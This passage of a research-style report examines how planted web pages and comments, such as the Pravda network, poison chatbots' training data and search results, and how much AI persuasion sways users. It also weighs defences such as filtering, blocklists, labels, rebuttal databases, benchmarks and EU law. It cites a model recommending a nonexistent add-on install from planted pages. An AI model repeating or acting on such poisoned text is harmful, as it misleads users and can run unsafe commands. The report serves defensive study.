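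*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports a much bigger experiment, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A chatbot told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the shift.

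The most persuasive chatbots also made more false statements. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that a model asked for enough facts eventually runs out of good ones. Planted pages could supply it with more claims and links to support them, though neither study tested this.

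A chatbot's single reply to a factual question is more like a short article than a debate. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The conversations moved people 2.9 points more, or 41% more, which implies that the message alone moved them by about seven points.

Newer models seem to persuade even better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. Conversations with the models available in August 2025 raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state tuition fees by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The difference may come partly from the extra time, since the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typical conversation included over 600 words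 from the chatbot. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so these figures don't show how much of the shift lasted.

### Ordinary answers with a slant

A planted page cannot easily make a chatbot try to persuade its users, because models mostly do not follow instructions hidden in web pages. Planted text usually has to influence users by changing what the chatbot mentions or how it describes something.

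An experiment with real products gives some idea of how much polluted answers change decisions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so random choices would land on a sponsored book 20% of the time. People picked one 22.4% of the time when a search engine ranked those books near the top, and 26.8% when a chatbot listed them first with neutral descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, people picked one 61.2% of the time.

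A planted page that only gets a product onto a chatbot's list is closer to the 26.8% case. A page full of invented praise might be more effective if the chatbot repeats it, but the experiment did not test this. Telling people afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted reduced the share who preferred their chosen book to a dollar in cash by only about five percentage points.

Two other experiments tested text that people only read. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike and student protests in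 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read one that GPT-4o wrote either without political instructions or with instructions to take a liberal or conservative viewpoint. All the accounts were factually accurate.

The table gives the shift in opinion in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Researchers conventionally call a shift of 0.2 small.

| What people read | Compared with | Shift towards the text's slant |
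|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ordinary history summary | Wikipedia | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o's liberal version | Wikipedia | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's conservative version | Wikipedia | 0.13 |
| Search summary stressing benefits | No summary | 0.25 |
| Search summary stressing harms | No summary | 0.27 |

The first row is the closest to everyday use, because nobody told the model to favour a side. The difference was small, a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and it came from only two historical events. But a reader who checked every fact in the summary would have found nothing to correct. The slant came from the model's own tendencies, and planted text might produce a similar slant or a much weaker one.

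The search summaries had less effect on what people intended to do than on what they thought. Those stressing harms changed both behavioural intentions and support for related policies, while those stressing benefits had no clear effect on either. Xu and colleagues also found that the summaries stressing benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic. If this holds more widely, data voids make both readers and chatbots easier to influence. However, the summaries stressing harms did not show the same pattern.

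People may not notice the slant even when they write the text themselves. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, some of them with a program that suggested slanted endings for their sentences. Those who saw the suggestions moved almost half a point towards the program's view on a five-point scale, and people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that about three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes did not reduce the shift in their views.

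Mor Naaman, who worked on the study, told Science News that flipping an election takes only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. If one in every hundred people who read a changed answer voted differently as a result, two million Pennsylvanians would have to read such an answer to change 20,000 votes. A general bias in a popular model might reach that many people, but a planted page about an obscure allegation almost certainly would not.

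*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Publicity about polluted chatbots could therefore make people less likely to believe false answers, but also less likely to accept accurate corrections.

### From opinions to actions

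Most of these studies measured opinions, on the assumption that whatever changes people's minds also changes what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested that assumption with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. After a chatbot conversation averaging seven minutes, people could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to a chatbot about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

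These are large effects for a real action, although signing a petition takes little effort and the researchers paid people to take part. More surprisingly, the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions of the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05, close to zero. In the second experiment, an instruction to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points.

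Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who already had. A campaign that plants text to win over opponents may therefore change some of their minds without changing what they do. A campaign that wants its own supporters to vote would need a chatbot that urges them to, and planted facts are unlikely to produce that.

### Why earlier campaigns seemed to do so little

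Reading propaganda can change opinions in an experiment. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), 24.4% of people agreed with the main claim of a real propaganda article without seeing it, while 47.4% agreed after reading it. For versions written by GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, the figure was 43.5%.

Researchers who looked for such effects outside experiments found little. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and checked which users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, Yevgeny Prigozhin's operation in St Petersburg. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political attitudes or voting. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures. Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 Twitter users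 for a month in late 2017 and found no substantial effect from interacting with the agency's accounts.

Neither study could rule out a small effect, or an effect on other platforms, but they suggest why the experiments may mislead. Goldstein and colleagues gave people an article to read, whereas the Russian accounts competed with everything else on Twitter and mostly reached strong Republicans, who needed little persuading. A chatbot's answer would face less of that competition, because the user has asked the question and gets one answer. The user would still hear from television, friends and other sources before deciding.

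Some scholars reply that these studies looked for the wrong effect. The Journal of Politics blog's *Propaganda That Sells* describes a long-running debate over whether autocrats' propaganda persuades people at all, or mainly intimidates and confuses them. A government's message can frighten people who don't believe it. Baden, Litvinenko and Asmolov (2026), in *Studying Propaganda as a Social Process*, argue that researchers who concentrate on disinformation miss the wider strategies it is part of.

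Planted text could influence readers by making a false claim seem disputed. In the Manchester and Bern audit, some answers that linked to the Pravda network presented its story as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader who rejects the story might still conclude that many people believe it, or spend time discussing it instead of something else.

This reply is plausible, but people could too easily use it to explain away any study that finds no effect, so it needs its own evidence. Researchers could ask people who have read a polluted answer how many others they think believe the claim, and which issues they consider most important. If their responses don't change either, that would count against the reply.

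A related objection is that studying one channel at a time will always make propaganda look weak. In the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein urge policymakers to look at the whole system, because propagandists move between channels. Seeing a rumour in a video and then having a chatbot confirm it may have more effect than either would alone. The experiments on AI persuasion mostly don't measure this combined effect, since they test one conversation or one page.

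### Officials, reporters and software

A polluter may not need to reach many people if one of them writes a briefing for a minister. In the Pew survey, 38% of employed Americans said they used chatbots for tasks at work. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. This shows that AI answers reach people with power, but not that any of those answers contained planted text or changed a decision.

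There is better evidence that institutions sometimes fail to check what AI gives them. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the consulting firm Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for some of the work. Earlier that year, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list by a freelance writer who had relied on AI, and most of the books on it did not exist.

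The models generated those errors without anyone planting them. But a planted claim would be harder for an editor or official to catch than an invented reference, because a search would find a page containing it. ChatGPT has already cited a Pravda site in answer to an analyst's unrelated question.

A slanted answer can also reach more people once someone copies it into a report or essay, where readers have no links to follow. If a journalist then publishes the claim, other AI systems may retrieve the article and treat it as confirmation.

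An AI agent can act on a polluted answer without a person reading it first. In the tests with planted pages, GPT-5.4-mini gave users the command to install an add-on that did not exist. An agent with permission to install software could have run that command itself. The studies of human persuasion don't apply to such an agent, because accepting a claim and acting on it are hardly separate steps.

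### The experiment nobody has run

No known study has traced planted text through an AI answer to a vote, a policy or a purchase. Guerra and colleagues traced planted pages into commercial chatbots' answers but did not show those answers to the public. Salvi and colleagues observed people choosing products, but they influenced the chatbot with instructions rather than planted text. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found phrases from official propaganda in DeepSeek's answers but left measuring their persuasive effect to future work.

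A purchase or a donation would be the easiest decision to test. Researchers could choose 100 small charities and publish accurate but one-sided pages praising a random 50 of them. They would then give people a few dollars to donate and a chatbot that searches the live web. For a random half of the people, the chatbot would ignore the new pages. If the praised charities got more money from the other group, whose chatbot could use the pages, the pages must have caused the difference. Saved copies of the answers would show whether the chatbot had used the pages. A survey a month later could check whether people still preferred the same charities.

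The experiment would have to be very large. If the pages changed one answer in five, and a changed answer altered the choice of one reader in twenty, the two groups would differ by only one percentage point. If about half of people would choose a praised charity anyway, researchers would need roughly 78,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is slightly more than took part in the *Science* study, the largest of the persuasion experiments.

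AI companies could test this more cheaply, and without planting anything. A company could take sites that investigators have already linked to an influence operation, hide them from its chatbot's searches for a random half of users, and compare the answers. It could then survey both groups on the subjects they had asked about. This would come close to the comparison that most investigations of real operations lack. It would also measure the effect on people who chose to ask the question, whereas the persuasion experiments paid people to discuss a subject the researchers picked.

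Votes are harder to study, because ballots are secret and researchers have to rely on what people say they did. Policy decisions are too few to compare averages, so investigators would have to trace a particular claim through documents, which mistakes in the text can help them do. If a government briefing ever calls Catherine Colonna "The Column", its author probably got the text from a Pravda site, directly or through a chatbot. Investigators would still have to find out whether the minister read the briefing and what the minister would have decided without it.

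## What defences have been tested

AI companies can try to keep planted text out without knowing whether polluted answers change votes. They can act when they collect training data, when a chatbot searches, and when it writes the answer. Governments and publishers can also change what information is available to find. Many published defences are only proposals, and most of the tests with numerical results are small.

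### Filtering training data

A company can block a website from its chatbot's searches, but DFRLab points out that a blocklist can't remove text that a model has already learned. The company has to filter that text out of the training data before training starts.

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, built a defence for Russian text. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe the company's 30-billion-parameter model, which it trained on 34 European languages, mostly from large public web datasets. They were concerned that Russian state-controlled media had polluted the web and, through it, AI systems. They first used blacklists of domains linked to propaganda, of the kind that Latvia's media regulator and similar bodies have banned, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining text.

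They therefore also filtered by topic. They used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a method that groups documents according to which words tend to occur together, to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

A topic filter works without knowing who published a page, so it can catch propaganda outside known government and news sites. Waight and colleagues found most of the text shared with Chinese state articles outside those sites. But the filter can't distinguish propaganda from other text on the same subject, so it would probably remove an exiled newspaper's report on the war in Ukraine and a historian's page about Stalin's prison camps. Russian propaganda written in English or Polish would stay unless its site was on a blacklist.

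Bergmanis and colleagues compared the base model with its rivals on five benchmarks of grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, which don't measure whether the filter changed what the model says about Ukraine. The filter might even have made the model easier to mislead later. In the retrieval experiments by Metales and colleagues, prior knowledge was the best protection against planted pages, and a model trained on less text about the war knows less about it. Text in the other 33 languages may make up for the missing knowledge. Comparing two small models, one trained on the filtered Russian text and one on the unfiltered text, would answer both questions with fairly little compute.

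Comments under articles need a different filter because the rest of the page is usually legitimate. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the article during text extraction, then deleting them or filtering them more strictly. A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare snapshots of the same page over time. If a remark about destroyed ballots appears in 2026 on a recipe page from 2019, the developer could treat the new text as risky. Common Crawl keeps old snapshots that could be used for this check.

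These proposals are untested, and each would lose some good text. On a technical help forum, the most useful answers are often in the replies. Comparing snapshots would flag every lively discussion and miss any comment that was already there when the crawler first visited.

Website owners could stop many planted comments earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and moderating comments. Graf and colleagues found WordPress, a common program for running websites, on 85.2% of the pages where they detected comments. The default settings on their own test copies of WordPress let automated programs post without an account, so changing this one program's defaults could protect many pages.

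None of these defences would hinder a propagandist who owns the website. DFRLab proposes auditing Common Crawl for such material and removing what is harmful before anyone trains on it. A shared audit would help smaller developers most, since they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it rigorously. The auditors would still have to recognise the harmful material. Some developers already rewrite pages in cleaner prose, but this can't replace an audit because most plain false claims survive it.

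### Blocking sites when a chatbot searches

The Global Disinformation Index tested a list meant to keep 191 sites out of Claude's search results, comparing 34 matched answers with and without the list. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for one with it.

The list made no clear difference to what Claude told the user. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of 34 answers under one condition and 13 of 34 under the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. With so few answers, the test could have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points, so it doesn't prove that such lists are useless.

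Blocking a source may not remove its claims, because other pages can repeat them. Suppose a company blocks the Russian outlets TASS and Sputnik, and someone asks whether Russia has captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. A site that isn't blocked may have copied the TASS report, much as an Azerbaijani website had republished the RT article that ChatGPT cited. A reputable newspaper may have quoted the Russian defence ministry. Even if no such page exists, the question still suggests the claim to the model, and blocking doesn't provide a page that contradicts it.

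Blocking may also remove a useful clue. Claude warned its user about Volnoye because all the reports it found came from Russian state media citing the ministry. If it had found only an unlisted copy with the agency's name removed, it might not have warned the user.

Lists should do more good where better sources are available, and the NATO centre's study of Latvia's election suggests that companies have considerable choice over which sources their products use. According to Propastop's summary of the study, *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), Google's Gemini cited sources linked to hostile states in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers, while Google's AI search product did so in 20%. Shortly before the vote, Claude almost completely stopped using Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, which may reflect a change to its search system or filters. If so, the change shows that a company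 can drop a source quickly, but not that the answers improved. Most of the factual answers were accurate anyway.

A company can add rebuttals as well as remove pages. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a test of both. One filter used NewsGuard's ratings of 35,000 publishers to keep unreliable sites and foreign influence operations out of the answers. The other checked the question and the answer against a database of known false claims, and gave the model a rebuttal whenever it found a match. When NewsGuard asked 30 questions about Russian falsehoods, the ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, and the filtered system never did.

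The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the database already contained debunks of the claims in the test. A system that failed one time in ten would also answer 30 questions without an error about 4% of the time. NewsGuard sells both datasets, and the test did not separate their effects. Still, the result suggests that chatbots benefit from having good rebuttals to draw on, which the Index's list did not provide. This only works if someone has written the rebuttal before the question arrives.

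### Labels, warnings and refusals

Labelling keeps a source available and tells the reader who is behind it. This suits questions about what a government wants, such as Moscow's demands in peace talks. It also takes little effort when the owner is already known. Even so, only 5.4% of the Latvian study's answers that cited the most-used hostile state media identified them as such, according to Propastop. The study recommends that companies label state-controlled sources and explain how they select sources.

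A label needs to be in the text of the answer, because few people open the links and anyone who copies a paragraph into a report may leave the links out. It is uncertain how much a label would help. The closest evidence is discouraging. When Salvi and colleagues told people which books a chatbot had been promoting, few changed their minds about the book they had chosen. But they were told only after choosing, whereas people would see a label before they chose.

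An accurate label can also fail to fix the problem. Claude used Russia's Central Election Commission as a source on how Latvia's electoral system works, although Latvian official sources have the same information. The information was not necessarily wrong, but citing a Latvian official source would have been a better remedy than a label.

A chatbot can tell the user when only one side has reported something. The Global Disinformation Index recommends this for any claim that more reputable outlets have not confirmed. In the Index's test, Claude already did this far more often than Mistral.

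Search systems could help by detecting copied reports and flagging them to the model, but the note that Metales and colleagues attached to such reports worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and not on two small models. Readers may also stop noticing warnings if every story from a single newspaper carries one, because much true local news has only one source.

Refusing to answer prevents a chatbot from repeating a falsehood, but also from correcting it. When chatbots stopped refusing to answer in NewsGuard's audits, corrections rose nearly as much as false answers did. This suggests that the earlier refusals prevented almost as many corrections as errors, though the audits used different claims.

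A narrower rule would let a chatbot answer more questions. It could decline to say who controls a village until two independent sources agree, and still answer questions about how elections work. Google already turns off its AI summaries for some searches about breaking news. But a chatbot that refuses too readily sends people elsewhere for an answer, possibly to the website that planted the claim.

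### Publishing reliable text

The Latvian study also recommends that public authorities treat AI as a separate information channel and make sure that reliable material exists in several languages. They can do this without cooperation from AI companies, and it can be inexpensive. A ministry or newspaper also has an initial advantage over a polluter. In the live-web tests by Guerra and colleagues, pages on an established website appeared in answers about twice as often as pages on new sites submitted to Google.

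Some data voids can't be filled in advance. Lawfare gives the example of a false story about a Danish F-16 pilot who did not exist. Nobody would have published a page about the pilot before the story began, so Denmark could only respond afterwards. Officials can decide beforehand who will answer such stories, in which languages and how fast.

Publishing more text may also fail to help on subjects that are already widely covered. Much has been written about whether Russian speakers face discrimination in Latvia, yet when chatbots answered that question, sources linked to hostile states appeared in as many as 80% of cases. A chatbot would have to select a new Russian-language page over those of large state outlets, and many newspapers make this impossible by blocking AI crawlers. Letting crawlers read existing Russian-language journalism might help more than commissioning new articles, though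 publishers would reasonably expect payment.

### Public benchmarks and independent audits

A benchmark works by letting buyers compare models and by embarrassing companies that do badly, rather than by filtering content. The Russian propaganda test released in 2026 by the Institute of the Estonian Language, a state research institute, has done some of this. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 95.2. Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026) noted that the institute had rated all four of Mistral's models as likely to use propaganda in their answers. An Estonian ministry choosing a model now has a reason to ask Mistral about that rating. It is unknown whether the publicity has led to any improvement.

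Buyers who look only at the headline score could miss a poor result on the propaganda test. The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, the leaderboard that includes the test, averages up to six benchmarks, most of which concern language and knowledge. A model that scored 90 on five of them and 30 on propaganda would average 80. If a model had not taken the propaganda test, its average would cover only the other benchmarks, with no penalty. The institute publishes the data behind the rankings, so anyone can check the separate scores.

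The choice of what to reward in training matters too. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reports a Ukrainian test in which the best models gave 38% to 40% "pro-Ukrainian" answers and the worst gave 7% to 18%. Whether an answer favours Ukraine doesn't determine whether it is accurate, so a developer who trained a model to score well on this test might replace one slant with another.

The Estonian test ran without web search, so it can't show what a chatbot's search system lets through. Repeated outside audits of the finished product, like the ten weeks of questions before and after Latvia's election, are needed to catch changes such as when Claude suddenly stopped using Sputnik Latvia as a source.

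### What companies say and what the law requires

Companies have published little about how they handle planted text. After the Demos study found five models citing the Foundation to Battle Injustice, Nilsson-Julien asked the models' makers for comment. OpenAI said dedicated teams disrupt low-credibility operations and suspected covert ones. Mistral said it invests continuously in detection and prevention. A person familiar with Anthropic described a threat intelligence team and said that Claude was designed to present a range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. Google and xAI had not replied by publication.

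None of these statements gave a success rate or a list of blocked sites. Presenting several perspectives helps when a dispute is real, but it can make an invented story look like one side of a debate.

Search companies have spam rules that apply whether or not a page is true, so they do not have to judge each claim. Google's policies forbid producing pages in bulk mainly to manipulate search rankings, which the Pravda network might well be doing. These rules may help explain why FDD's researchers found no Pravda pages on Google for a question on which Claude, using another search engine, had cited the network. The rules are much weaker against a few well-made pages on a respectable-looking site.

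Governments can act against the publishers. In April 2026 the European Union sanctioned Euromore, a media platform, and Pravfond, a Russian foundation for "compatriots" abroad. It froze their assets and barred Europeans from dealing with them (Giannetti, *Russia*, 2026). The EU's Council said Pravfond's legal and analytical output systematically reinforced Kremlin disinformation (Reuters, *EU imposes sanctions on two Russian entities*, 2026). The legal framework for the sanctions dates from October 2024 and also covers Russian hybrid activities against countries outside the EU (EEAS, *Russian hybrid threats*, 2026).

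Sanctions can make it harder to pay writers or rent servers in Europe, but they don't remove pages from a search index or a trained model. The Foundation to Battle Injustice was under both EU and American sanctions when Demos tested five models on its claims, and all five still cited it.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online services, puts duties on the AI company instead. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act, a first for an AI chatbot. The strictest rules start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026.

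OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, which under Article 34 of the Act include effects on civic discourse and elections. Article 37 also requires a yearly independent audit. The maximum fine is 6% of annual global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. The Act doesn't specify which sources a chatbot may use or what error rate is acceptable. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the company.

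### Objections to source lists

Blacklists, labels and publisher ratings depend on someone deciding which outlets they should cover. In the Latvian study, counting only sources that hostile states own directly, not those they merely influence, roughly halves the rate for Russian-language answers, to 17.8%. The most frequently cited source overall was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet that operates in Latvia and, in the researchers' judgement, follows Kremlin narratives. A list based only on ownership would omit it, but adding it would mean an AI company penalising a news outlet in an EU country for its editorial line.

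Reasonable people disagree about where to draw that line, as the dispute over whether Al Jazeera counts as propaganda shows. Publishing the list, giving reasons for each entry and letting outlets appeal would reduce the risk of abuse but not remove it. An AI company that accepts a list from a regulator in Riga will find it harder to refuse one from a government that wants exiled newspapers blocked, and those newspapers are often the best alternative to state media in their language.

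Banned publishers do move to new addresses, as critics also object, but a replacement site has to be found and indexed before it can influence anyone. Guerra and colleagues' pages on new sites never appeared in answers unless the team had submitted the sites to Google. A ban list updated every week could therefore keep a polluter starting again, though one updated once a year probably couldn't.

Governments may respond to foreign propaganda by planting text of their own. The advice to publish reliable material for AI systems is sensible, but Brad Parscale similarly defended Israel's network of websites as a way to put accurate information into AI. The two differ partly in whether the publisher is visible. If Latvia's election commission explains in Russian how it counts votes, on its own website under its own name, a chatbot can attribute the explanation and a reader can discount it. If Latvia's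 government spread the same text across eleven sites with invented names, it would be exploiting the weakness it wants AI companies to fix.
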